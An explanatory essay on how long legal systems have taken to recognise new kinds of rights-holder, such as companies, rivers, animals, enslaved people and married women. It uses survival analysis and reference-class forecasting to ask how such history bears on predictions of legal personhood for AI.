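# How long legal systems take to recognise new kinds of rights-holder, and what that implies for AI

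## What does it mean for the law to recognise a new kind of rights-holder?

Legal personhood is the status that allows a being or an organisation to hold rights or duties in its own name. Today human beings have it, as do companies, states and foundations. But slave-owning societies treated some people as property, and under the English doctrine of coverture a married woman's legal status largely merged into her husband's. Companies at the time had powers that both groups lacked. Legislatures and courts later extended full status to the excluded people, and more recently a few have extended some form of it to rivers and ecosystems. Campaigners want something similar for animals. People now also debate legal personhood for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some confidently predict when lawmakers will act.

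A prediction that AI will have legal rights by 2030 can't be judged unless it specifies which right, where, and granted by whom. A state law against abusing companion robots might count, and so might a court ruling that lets software own a bank account. On a generous reading, the prediction came true in 2017, when Saudi Arabia conferred "citizenship" on Sophia, a humanoid robot built by Hanson Robotics. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) calls that a publicity stunt, which seems right, but the prediction's wording doesn't exclude it. On a strict reading, which requires AI systems to have every right an adult citizen has, the prediction could stay false indefinitely.

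Some real forecasts also have the fault that no event could show them to be wrong. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* describes legal rights for AI, at least in some jurisdictions, as "a matter of time".

People who write questions for prediction markets have to define legal recognition precisely enough to settle the bets. Manifold is a site where users trade, mostly in play money, on the answers to questions about the future. Under Manifold's *When will a US court first rule that an AI is legally a person*, one user asked whether "person" meant a person like the user or a person like a limited company. The question's creator replied that either would do, then added that if a court invents a category in between, the AI must have the majority of the rights that other legal persons have. That question settles on the first ruling, even if a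 higher court later overturns it. Under Manifold's *Will an animal in the US be recognized as a person*, a lower court's ruling does not count if higher courts end up rejecting it. A ruling that granted personhood and was later overturned would therefore count for an AI but not for an animal.

Prices on the site show how much the wording matters. In May 2026 traders put 22% on some country granting an AI legal personhood by the end of 2030, and 35% on some country's government recognising an AI as a "person" deserving of some rights before 2029. If those were the same event, the earlier deadline could not have the higher probability. Either traders thought "some rights" was an easier test than "legal personhood" or the prices are noisy, and probably both are true. In *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, Metaculus, another forecasting site, combined two different events in one question, which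 was whether AI would gain legal rights or protection from abuse anywhere in the United States before 2035. A single state's cruelty law would be enough for a "yes". Manifold's *Will the US recognize AI property rights under federal law before 2040?* specifies the right, the level of government and the date, and excludes proposals, state laws and symbolic gestures, so people who disagree about the probability are at least disagreeing about the same event.

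### Persons, standing and guardians

A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. A human being with that status is a natural person. A non-human entity that has it by law, such as a company, is a juristic person (called an "artificial person" in older books). The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone similarly distinguished persons formed by "the God of nature" from those that human laws devise "for the purposes of society and government". The Oregon Court of Appeals quoted him in *Justice v. Vercher* (2022).

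Lawyers disagree about how many rights an entity needs to be a legal person. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) describes an orthodox view on which, in its simplest version, a single right or duty is enough. In 2014 a New York court refused rights to a chimpanzee because it held that legal persons must also be able to bear duties. Kurki points out the awkward result that babies would not be legal persons either. Kurki instead treats personhood as a bundle of separable items, including protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, immunity from being property, access to the courts, the power to make contracts and liability for wrongs. Ordinary adults and companies have most of these, other entities may have a few, and there is no sharp line at which personhood begins.

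Kurki concedes that the orthodox view is simpler. But the bundle view works better for dating recognition, because each item in the bundle has its own date and a trivial right does not count as full legal personhood. It also fits the American record. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest (2024), a former federal judge, finds that US law has never had a single definition of "person" and that people who counted as persons have held very different sets of rights.

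Standing is the right to bring a case before a court. A guardian is a human who acts in court for an entity that cannot act for itself. For example, a baby can own a house and be a party to a lawsuit over it, but an adult has to instruct the lawyer. Having a guardian is not a sign of low status, because a newborn has protections of life and liberty that no company has.

### Four steps of status

The law can protect an animal without letting it sue. In 2017 a horse in Oregon was found 300 pounds underweight, with lice and frostbite, and its owner pleaded guilty to criminal neglect. The following year the director of the rescue organisation that had taken the horse in sued the former owner in the horse's name, asking for the cost of future care and damages for pain and suffering. The Oregon Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of the case because only human beings and entities created by human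 law can sue in Oregon, and a horse is neither. The court read the cruelty statute as limiting what owners may do with their property, not as giving animals rights.

Companies have the **capacity to own, contract and sue**. Kurki gives the example of Mary, who opens a veterinary practice and sets up Mary Inc. to keep its money apart from her own. She signs some contracts as Mary and others as Mary Inc., and a creditor of one is not automatically a creditor of the other. Unlike a human being, Mary Inc. can also be sold.

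**The law can give an entity rights for its own sake, with a guardian to enforce them.** A New Zealand statute treats the Whanganui River as a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua, describes it as "a spiritual and physical entity", and has humans speak for it. The practical advantage is that a case about damage to a river no longer depends on finding a landowner whose own interests have suffered. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue that the legal person here is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, because a legislature can abolish this type of legal person at will but cannot abolish a river. On their reading, the river's legal status is much like a company's. The statute's language, and often the campaigners' demands, suggest instead that the river itself holds the rights, so it makes sense to treat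 rivers and companies separately when measuring how long recognition took.

An adult citizen with **full rights** can vote, speak freely, marry, and own property and make contracts without a representative, and is personally responsible for any crimes they commit. The state also has much less power over this status than over a company's. Alexander and Simon (2026) point out in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that a government may dissolve a company it has created, but no government may revoke a natural person's fundamental rights.

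What each step includes varies by country, which is one more reason for a forecast to name the place. Companies have free-speech rights in some jurisdictions, as Alexander and colleagues note, and in the United States they hold several constitutional rights. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, which opposes AI personhood, uses a cruder scale. It separates the "thin" status of companies and rivers from the "thick" status of citizens, and puts free speech on the thick side, which is too simple for jurisdictions where companies have that right.

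### Why one step does not bring the next

The order above is roughly by resemblance to an adult human's position, but an entity need not move through it in sequence. Companies can own property and make contracts, although no cruelty law has ever covered them. Kurki records that enslaved people in the American South were property, yet were liable under criminal law and could appeal against convictions.

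The Oregon horse shows that an entity can gain many elements of legal status without being recognised as a legal person. It was covered by animal-welfare statutes that the state's supreme court calls among the most protective in the country. It had a trust fund for its lifelong care, which Oregon law allows and a human can enforce. Oregon courts had also classed animals as "victims" under a statute on when several offences merge into one. The horse's lawyers argued that together these amounted to a limited personhood. The Oregon Court of Appeals disagreed, partly because it thought so large a change belonged to the legislature, and partly because it had concerns about a guardian speaking for a horse. The judges said that a baby's guardian can draw on general knowledge of what humans want, while someone who speaks for a horse has to guess and may be serving a cause of their own. As evidence,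 they cited the rescuers' decision to rename the horse Justice.

The gap between a company's status and a citizen's is wider still. Alexander and colleagues maintain that there is no "upgrading" from one to the other. In their view, the state creates a company and gives it whatever rights lawmakers find convenient, whereas it acknowledges a natural person as someone who already existed. If they are right, an AI system that gained a company's powers would be no closer in law to the protections of a human being.

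Kurki reports a softer proposal from the legal scholar Eva Bernet Kempers, that animals could reach personhood from the bottom up, through many small improvements that a legislature eventually ratifies. This is compatible with the Oregon ruling. The judges denied that protection logically implies standing, but they left open whether places that adopt strong protection tend to grant standing later. Only cases with known dates can answer that historical question.

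### Moral claims and practical claims

People make a moral claim for an entity's legal status when they argue that the entity deserves it, and a practical claim when they argue that the status would be useful to others. Chesterman calls these rationales inherent and instrumental. The case for company personhood is mostly practical, since it makes trade and lawsuits simpler. The case for animals is mostly moral, but pet trusts exist chiefly because owners care about what happens to their own pets. People make both kinds of claim for rivers, and also a symbolic one, that legal status expresses respect for the beliefs of an indigenous people.

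There are both practical and moral arguments for giving AI systems rights. The law-review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that giving advanced systems basic private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts, would make humans safer. Others say that a system able to suffer would be owed protection whether or not anyone else benefited.

An objection that defeats one of these claims can be irrelevant to the other. One practical proposal is to make AI systems liable for the harm they cause. Chesterman replies that a self-driving car with its own legal personality would pay its victims nothing if it owned nothing, and that its manufacturer would escape liability. This is a strong answer to the proposal, but it has no bearing on whether the car's software can suffer. Similarly, doubts about machine sentience don't weaken a proposal based on commercial convenience, since Mary Inc.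 is a legal person even though nobody thinks it has feelings.

Practical claims may also win recognition faster than moral ones. The people who gain from a practical claim already have votes, money and lawyers. A moral claim usually requires existing rights-holders to give something up for a party that cannot lobby for itself, and its advocates must first persuade them that the party has interests at all. Even a persuasive moral case may not convince a judge because, as Kurki notes, a moral reason for granting status is not automatically a legal one. This is a hypothesis until someone compares how long the two kinds of claim have taken to win recognition.

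The type of argument for recognising a rights-holder also does not determine which legal status is proposed. Alexander and Simon defend the possibility of natural personhood, the most demanding status, for some future AI systems, largely for practical reasons. They think that systems with secure rights might cooperate with humans more readily, including when humans want to switch them off.

### Base rates and reference classes

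A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases. The reference class is the set of past cases judged comparable enough to supply a base rate. For example, a couple who put their flat on the market in March might want to know whether it will sell by June. They can look up the last twenty similar flats offered for sale nearby, which form the reference class. If twelve of them sold within three months, the base rate is 60%, and the couple can start from that figure and move up a little for their new kitchen.

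Forecasters start with the base rate because the details of a single case are so persuasive. Anyone can tell a story in which the kitchen secures the sale. The twenty past sales already include problems the couple would never have thought to list, such as the buyers whose loans fell through and the surveyor who found damp. Other people can also check a base rate. Its weakness is that it depends on which past cases are counted. If the couple had counted only flats above a bar, they might have found four sales in ten.

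That choice is harder with AI, because there is no stock of earlier AI systems that won or failed to win legal status. People have to take cases from other kinds of entity, and they do so in passing, often without noticing. Brakel gives two examples from 2026. The United Foundation for AI Rights, a campaign group, compares bans on AI personhood to the laws that once denied women the vote, which makes excluded humans its reference class. President Javier Milei of Argentina writes about "non-human corporations", which makes companies his. The two comparisons concern different steps of status and rest on different kinds of claim, so a waiting time taken from one cannot support a forecast about the other.

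## How do you turn history into a base rate?

To measure how long a group waited for legal status, a historian has to pick a start year and an end year. Either choice can change the answer by decades, so the same rules for picking them have to apply to every case.

### When the clock starts and stops

The start date is the year of the first published or organised demand for a given legal status. A pamphlet or the founding of a campaign society counts, but a remark in a private letter does not. The demand must be for that specific status, so an essay urging farmers to treat horses gently does not set the start date for a horse's right to sue.

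First recognition is the first time any state, province or country grants the status, by law or by court ruling. Settled recognition comes when the status applies throughout the country studied or, for matters of state law, in more than half of its states. The gap is the number of years from the start date to first or settled recognition. If a campaign has not succeeded by December 2026, it is a still-waiting case, and we know only that its gap is longer than the campaign has lasted so far.

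The start date is the easiest of these to manipulate. In a hypothetical campaign, a philosopher publishes a demand in 1820, supporters form a society in 1850, a legislator introduces the first bill in 1870, and the province passes it in 1880. The rule above counts from the philosopher's essay, which gives 60 years. Counting from the society gives 30, and counting from the bill gives 10. All three figures are accurate, but someone who wanted to show that the law moves quickly would quote the 10.

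Under this rule, successful movements may get start dates that are too early, and therefore gaps that are too long, because historians search for their forerunners and have less reason to do the same for failed movements. Where historians disagree about a date, the best anyone can do is give both years and both gaps.

In *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for cancer researchers, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) tell readers to state what the event is and when observation starts and finishes. One of their data sets covers 825 women diagnosed with ovarian cancer at various times in the 1990s. Each woman's clock starts at her own diagnosis, so statisticians can compare a patient diagnosed in 1991 with one diagnosed in 1998 at the same length of time after diagnosis. Giving each campaign a start date likewise lets us compare one from the 1790s with one from the 1970s after the same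 number of years.

### What a list of victories leaves out

Averaging the time the famous victories took would underestimate how long recognition takes, because the average leaves out campaigns that haven't yet succeeded. A campaign that began in 1950 and needs 200 years, for example, can't be counted until 2150. Adding more victories doesn't help, because the unfinished campaigns would still be missing.

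The same habit misleads people about causes. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) re-examines a claim from development economics. Scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all of their governments tightly controlled labour, and concluded that suppressing unions helped growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression explained about 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries, which the earlier scholars had not studied, had repressed labour just as often.

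Geddes adds that such a simple test cannot prove the original theory false, but it does show that the five countries were never evidence for it. Similarly, if someone studied only successful rights campaigns and found that all of them had wealthy patrons, that would not be evidence that patrons help, because the failed campaigns might have had them too.

Picking cases by region can cause a similar problem. Geddes found that repression seemed to explain 56% of the variation in growth within East Asia. But East Asian economies had grown unusually fast on average, so choosing the region was close to choosing cases by their outcome. Campaigns in the countries with the best-known reform movements may be unrepresentative in the same way.

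Including cases that are still awaiting recognition removes much of the bias, though probably not all of it. Some campaigns must have failed so completely that they left no record, and no method can count those. Estimates from the surviving record are therefore more likely to understate how long recognition takes than to overstate it.

### Counting cases that are still waiting

Estimates of how long recognition takes should include campaigns that have not yet succeeded. If a campaign has gone 60 years without success, its gap is longer than 60 years, and leaving it out discards the strongest evidence that recognition can be slow. Treating it as if it had succeeded today would also be wrong, because that would understate the gap.

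Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, published the standard solution in 1958. They had worked on the problem separately as graduate students at Princeton, and a journal editor advised them to merge their manuscripts, according to *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*. Their method estimates S(t), the share of cases that are still without recognition t years after their start dates:

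S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over all the recognition times up to t

Here d is the number of cases that won recognition at a given time, and n is the number still waiting just before it. Each factor is the chance that a case still waiting just before that time is still waiting just after it. We multiply the factors because a case can only be waiting after 20 years if it was also waiting after 5. A case that is still waiting when last observed counts in n until then, as *Censoring in Clinical Trials* explains for patients, but never counts in d.

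The following five campaigns are invented. Three won recognition, after 5, 20 and 35 years. Two are still waiting, after 30 and 60 years.

| Years since start date | What happened | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Recognition | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 20 | Recognition | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 30 | Still waiting, leaves the count | – | – | – | 0.6 |
| 35 | Recognition | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
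| 60 | Still waiting, leaves the count | – | – | – | 0.3 |

The median gap is the time at which S first falls to one half or below, which here is 35 years. Counting only the three successes gives a median of 20. Treating the two waiting campaigns as if they had won today gives 30, which is still too low.

The error can be much larger than this. In an example from Kaplan and Meier, a laboratory starts testing 100 items at the beginning of one year and 1,000 more at the beginning of the next, and must report at the end of the second year. Of the first batch, 30 last one year and 15 of those last two. Of the second batch, 250 last one year and are still working when the test ends. Leaving out those 250 items would give a two-year survival rate of 15 in 850, or under 2%. The correct method gives about 13%, because 280 of the 1,100 items lasted a first year, and 15 of the 30 that were followed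 for a second year lasted that too.

With only five campaigns, the estimate is fragile. Kaplan and Meier's variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.24 on the final value of 0.3. If the campaign that won after 35 years were instead still going, S would never fall below 0.6 and there would be no median to report. Clark and colleagues warn that the far end of such a curve is often so uncertain that it is hard to interpret, and suggest cutting the plot short.

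Beyond 60 years, the invented data show only that S is between 0 and 0.3. They also can't distinguish a campaign that will win in year 90 from one that will never win.

The method also assumes that cases that drop out of the count have the same prospects as those that remain, which is doubtful for legal history. All campaigns still waiting drop out in December 2026, so the ones with short waits are the recent ones. If legislatures now act faster or slower than they did in the nineteenth century, old successes are a poor guide to how recent campaigns will end. Kaplan and Meier mention a medical equivalent, in which surgeons change their technique five years before someone analyses the data. Splitting the cases by century would test for such a change, but would leave even fewer cases in each group.

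### A constant yearly rate

A cruder estimate treats the chance of recognition as the same every year. The five invented campaigns total 150 years of waiting (5 + 20 + 35 + 30 + 60) and produced three recognitions, so the rate is 3/150, or 2% a year. The chance of recognition within ten years is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. Someone who included only the three successful campaigns would divide 3 by 60, get 5% a year, and forecast a 40% chance over the same decade.

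Start dates also matter. If a historian found that all five campaigns began 20 years earlier than previously thought, the total wait would be 250 years, the annual rate would fall to 1.2%, and the ten-year chance would be 11%.

The two methods can disagree sharply about a campaign that is already under way. Under Kaplan–Meier, S falls from 0.6 at year 20 to 0.3 at year 35, so a case that has waited 20 years has a 50% chance of recognition in the next 15. The constant rate gives 26%. The 50% depends on a single recognition, when only two cases were left in the count, so it is not very reliable. But the constant rate is steadier only because it assumes that a campaign in its third year has the same yearly chance as one in its hundredth. Campaigns might gain momentum as they age, or the winnable ones might succeed early, leaving those with little chance. With a small sample, it makes sense to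 calculate both figures and treat a large difference between them as a sign of how uncertain the estimate is.

### "First anywhere" comes sooner than "here"

Suppose that every jurisdiction has a 1% chance each year of granting some new status. The chance that a particular jurisdiction grants it within five years is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 5%. If fifty jurisdictions decide independently, the chance that at least one grants it within five years is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or 92%. The median wait is about 69 years for a single jurisdiction but less than two years for the first of the fifty, even though each jurisdiction's yearly chance is the same in both cases.

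This is why Manifold's questions about "some country" and its question about US federal law need very different answers, even from a forecaster who holds the same view throughout of how receptive lawmakers are. First recognition means first anywhere, so the historical gaps that end there already reflect the number of jurisdictions that could have gone first. A forecaster who takes a yearly rate from those gaps and then multiplies it up for fifty jurisdictions double-counts the effect of having many jurisdictions. For a forecast about one country, settled recognition is the better guide.

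The 92% figure assumes that jurisdictions act independently, but they often share a legal tradition, read the same judgments and respond to the same events. If the fifty consisted of ten blocs of five that always acted together, there would be only ten independent chances a year, and the five-year figure would drop to 40%. If all fifty always acted together, it would be 5%, the same as for a single jurisdiction.

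Deterrence also lowers the figure. A well-argued judgment refusing a claim gives judges elsewhere a reason to refuse, and a campaign in one state may prompt its neighbours to pass a ban before anyone seeks recognition there. A forecaster who gives each place a constant 1% chance will miss this.

Copying, by contrast, can't bring forward the first recognition, because there is nothing yet to copy, but it shortens the wait everywhere else. A country's 1% might become 5% once a neighbour has acted, so a forecast about that country should change as soon as the first recognition happens abroad. Copying also makes a data set look bigger than it is. If twelve states adopt the same model statute within three years, a historian could record twelve recognitions of what is closer to a single decision. The Kaplan–Meier calculation assumes that events occur independently, so treating copies as separate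 events would make the estimate look far more precise than it should.

### Where the method comes from

Forecasting from the record of similar cases goes back to a textbook project in the 1970s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school course on judgment and decision making for Israel's education ministry. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the work would take, and the answers ranged from eighteen months to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's, said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody used. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on similar teams a fluke, and argues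 that the case for such forecasts has to rest on general grounds.

The general case for using base rates comes from *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US defence department's research agency. *Intuitive Prediction* distinguishes information about the case at hand from information about how similar cases turned out, and argues that people, including experts, neglect the second kind even when they have it. In its five-step remedy, the forecaster chooses a reference class, works out the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how predictable such outcomes are, and moves the estimate towards the class average, going further the less predictable they are.

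Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its kind average 4,000. The publisher would expect to pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so they convert the 80% to a predictability score of 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. With a score of zero, the publisher should forecast 4,000 for every book, however good it seemed. Nobody has a long record of forecasting new legal statuses, so a high score is hard to justify, and a forecast should stay close to the class average.

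Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) applied the argument to business decisions. They attribute over-optimistic forecasts to an "inside view" that anchors on plans and scenarios, and describe a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), by the planning researcher Flyvbjerg, reported the first practical use of his version, reference class forecasting, which bases an estimate on how comparable projects turned out. The British government adopted it for large transport projects in 2004. Rail costs had overrun forecasts by an average of 45% and road costs by 20%, with no improvement in 70 years.

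### Does it work?

There is less evidence that this improves forecasts than the method's reputation suggests. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures. Flyvbjerg cites an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Another group, who were first asked about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave expected ratings that were 20% lower but still overconfident. The record of overruns shows that ordinary forecasts were bad, but that doesn't quite show that the alternative is good.

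The best test comes from a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over an untrained group. They measured accuracy by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities people gave and what happened. The questions were about world politics, which is closer to legal recognition than railway budgets are. But the training also covered habits other than using base rates. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, reports that people who learned to think through scenarios instead improved by about as much, so perhaps any structured practice helps.

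A base rate also needs enough cases. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, puts the usual minimum at 20 to 30 past projects. Engineers can find that many dams, but researchers probably can't find that many comparable new kinds of rights-holder, so a base rate for legal recognition will have wide margins of error even if every date is right.

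Flyvbjerg concedes that the method may miss outcomes outside all precedent, and that a reference class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that changing the quantity being forecast can partly solve the second problem. It may be possible to compare the percentages by which two very different inventions exceed their budgets, even if their costs are not comparable. Similarly, one can count the years between the first demand for recognition and the first law granting it for both rivers and married women, though they have little in common.

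### Every case belongs to many classes

The most serious objection is that everything belongs to more than one class, and the base rate depends on which class you choose. Campaigners who liken AI systems to women denied the vote and a president who likens them to companies could each calculate a base rate correctly and still disagree.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and have usually treated it as a difficulty for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that rival accounts have versions of it as well, including the one that defines probability as a person's degree of belief. If so, forecasters can't avoid the problem by using judgment instead of base rates. Someone who says "AI is different, so history is irrelevant" still has to classify AI in some way to arrive at a probability. Hájek's argument doesn't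 establish which class to use.

Practitioners use rules of thumb to choose a reference class. Flyvbjerg wants a class broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough for its cases to be comparable. Kahneman and Tversky describe the same trade-off for a publisher. All books of the same general type may be too varied, and one author's earlier books may be too few to cover what could happen next, so books on the same topic may be the best compromise. This advice is sensible, but it assumes people agree about what makes two cases alike, which is most of what they disagree about with AI.

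Roth and Tolbert give a more technical reply in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*. They argue that someone who makes many predictions at once can use statistical tools to reduce the problem across the whole set, but they accept that these tools cannot solve it for an individual case. The tools therefore help little with a forecast about AI's legal status, which is a single question with no long run of similar ones to check it against.

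The practical approach is to calculate a separate base rate for each plausible class before pooling any of them. If the ten-year chance were 5% based on companies, 8% based on animals and 11% based on excluded groups of people, the choice of class would hardly matter for planning the next decade. But if the estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, reporting the average would hide a disagreement about what AI systems are, which more historical dates would not resolve.

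## How long did excluded groups of people wait for legal status?

People who compare AI systems to excluded humans cite slavery as well as women's suffrage. Chesterman calls the analogy with emancipation "powerful but perilous", because equating software with oppressed people could trivialise what those people won. Whether or not the analogies are fair, the dates are known well enough to measure how long each group waited for legal status.

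The gaps below run from the earliest known demand anywhere to first recognition, and from the earliest known demand in the country concerned to settled recognition. A grant that a government later took back does not count as first recognition.

### Slavery

In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, took a written protest against slavery to their local meeting. Mueller's *Early Protests* calls it the first organised one in the Americas. The men argued from the Golden Rule that, because they would not want to be stolen and sold abroad, they should not buy people whom others had stolen. They also wrote that there ought to be "liberty of ye body", which makes the document a demand for legal status as well as for decent behaviour.

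The local Quaker meeting passed the protest up to the quarterly meeting, which called the matter too weighty to decide. The yearly meeting then declined to give a judgment because slavery concerned so many other places. The Quakers did not officially denounce slavery for another 88 years. The protest went missing and was not published until 1844, so few earlier abolitionists can have read it.

Earlier start dates are possible. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) mentions a Quaker missionary who spoke against slavery in 1676 and a 1680 book that may have been the first English abolitionist treatise. But one man's speech is not an organised demand, and the book's title calls for admitting Africans and Native Americans to the Church, not for freeing them. Someone who thinks that four men's unpublished letter doesn't count either could start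 in 1700, when the New England judge Samuel Sewall published an antislavery pamphlet. That would shorten the gaps by only 12 years.

Vermont, then in effect an independent republic, abolished adult slavery in its constitution of 1777, 89 years after the Germantown petition of 1688. *The Problem of Slavery in Early Vermont, 1777-1810* (Whitfield 2014) shows that this achieved much less than its reputation suggests. The constitution freed women over 18 and men over 21, but it left children in bondage and had no enforcement provisions. A judge on the state's supreme court continued to own slaves. Kidnappers sold black children in other states and in Canada, and legislators did not set serious penalties until 1806, when they introduced whipping and up to seven years in prison. Counting to 1806 would make the gap 118 years, but this report dates first recognition by what the law provides, so it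 uses 1777.

Georgia's founders had banned slavery even earlier, in 1735. Anthis and Anthis attribute the ban mainly to security, because Spain held neighbouring Florida and offered freedom to enslaved people who would fight for the Spanish. The colony's trustees lifted the ban about fifteen years later, so it doesn't count as lasting abolition. In the French colony of St Domingue, enslaved people freed themselves by revolution without waiting for a legislature, and founded Haiti in 1804, 116 years after the 1688 Germantown petition.

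British campaigners organised long before they asked for emancipation. IALS (2021), a legal research institute in London, treats the Somerset case of 1772 as background to abolition, but the case concerned only whether a master could force an enslaved person in England onto a ship for sale in Jamaica. Three hundred Quakers sent Parliament its first petition against the slave trade in 1783, according to Recovered Histories' *Anti-Slavery Movement*. In 1787 some of them founded the Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade with the campaigners Thomas Clarkson and Granville Sharp. The House of Commons voted in 1792 to abolish the trade gradually, but the House of Lords postponed the measure, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807.

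The ban freed nobody, and about 700,000 people were still in slavery in the British West Indies when it took effect. Baker (2024) explains in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* that the abolitionists had deliberately left slavery itself alone. Plantation owners had a strong lobby in Parliament and regarded any attack on slavery as an attack on property. The abolitionists also expected that once the trade stopped, conditions would improve and slavery would then fade away.

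By 1823 they could see that this was not happening. They formed the London Anti-Slavery Society to ask for gradual emancipation, and its leader in the Commons, Thomas Fowell Buxton, told MPs that slavery would end, "though not speedily". Prospects improved when a Whig government took office in 1830. The next year younger abolitionists founded the Agency Committee, which demanded immediate freedom. Around 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica revolted that Christmas, and after reports of how brutally the authorities had suppressed the revolt, some in the Commons called for emancipation to prevent more bloodshed. Meanwhile, electoral reform abolished most of the "rotten boroughs", tiny constituencies where planters had installed allies. At the 1832 election voters elected more than 200 candidates who had pledged to abolish colonial slavery at once.

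Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in August 1833. Its preamble calls it "just and expedient" to free the enslaved and to compensate their owners (Irish Statute Book, *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*). The owners received £20 million, equal to 40% of government spending that year, and the people they had owned received nothing. To claim the money, owners filled in forms that sorted enslaved people by type of work and gave their value in sterling. One objector to the terms asked whether it was just that "the unfortunate proprietor should be the only sufferer". The government did not finish repaying the resulting debt until 2015, according to The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*.

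Britain's Slavery Abolition Act 1833 freed children under six on 1 August 1834. Older enslaved people became "apprentices", who had to keep working for the same owner without pay. But employers could not remove apprentices from the colony or split up their families, and apprentices could buy their release even if the employer objected. Apprenticeship lasted until 1 August 1838. The Act did not apply to India, Ceylon or St Helena.

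The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 came 10 years after the Anti-Slavery Society was founded in 1823, 46 years after the committee of 1787, and 145 years after the Germantown petition of 1688, which was written in a British colony. Counting to 1838 instead adds five years to each wait. The choice of dates directly affects a forecast. At a constant yearly rate, one success in 10 years implies a 10% chance each year, one in 46 about 2%, and one in 145 0.7%.

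The 46-year figure is the hardest to justify, because the committee of 1787 demanded an end to the slave trade, while the rules start the count from a demand for the status itself. The 10-year figure leaves out everyone who asked for emancipation before 1823. The remaining figure, 145 years, is consistent with the other cases, but it is a poor guide to how fast a well-organised campaign can win, since for much of that time the opponents of slavery were scattered writers and Quaker meetings.

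In the United States, the worst legal setback came only eight years before abolition. Dred Scott, an enslaved man, sued for his freedom because his former master had taken him to live in places where slavery was illegal. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that Scott had no standing to sue. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that black people could never be citizens and had "no rights which the white man was bound to respect" (Teaching American History, *Dred Scott v. Sandford*). The court also ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories.

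During the Civil War, President Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 applied only to areas in rebellion, leaving slavery in place in the loyal border states. The Senate passed a constitutional amendment abolishing slavery in April 1864, but the House of Representatives did not, and Lincoln insisted on adding it to his party's election platform. The House approved it by 119 votes to 56 in January 1865, and enough states had ratified it by 6 December, according to the National Archives' *13th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution*. The amendment still allows forced labour as a punishment for crime. Ratification came 177 years after the Germantown petition. A forecast for the next decade based on Dred Scott would have been badly wrong.

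The sensible date for settled recognition of enslaved people in the United States is 1865, when abolition applied in every state. Slavery was a matter of state law, and the usual test for such matters is recognition in more than half of the states. That test would give 1850, when California joined as the sixteenth free state out of 31. But more than three million people were still enslaved then, and in 1857 the Supreme Court denied black Americans citizenship in every state.

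The British and American abolition movements were also connected, so treating the two countries as independent cases would overstate the evidence. Anthis and Anthis note that the American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison visited the British leaders to learn from them, and that the British campaigner George Thompson toured the United States soon after the 1833 Act.

### Married women's property

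Chesterman attributes this summary of coverture to Blackstone: "husband and wife are one person, and the husband is that person". *The Gains from Self-Ownership and the Expansion of Women's Rights* (Geddes and Lueck, 2001) describes its practical effects. A wife could not make contracts, buy or sell property, sue, or write a will. Her husband owned her wages, controlled any property she brought to the marriage, and could tell a shopkeeper not to sell to her.

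Widows, deserted wives, sailors' wives and the Queen were exempt and could act for themselves. A couple could also sign a marriage settlement, which kept some property under the wife's control and could be enforced in special courts. Geddes and Lueck cite a study of 638 settlements made in South Carolina between 1785 and 1830, in which wealthy and upper-middle-class couples were over-represented. A settlement needed the husband's consent, so it was a private exemption rather than a legal status that wives held in their own right.

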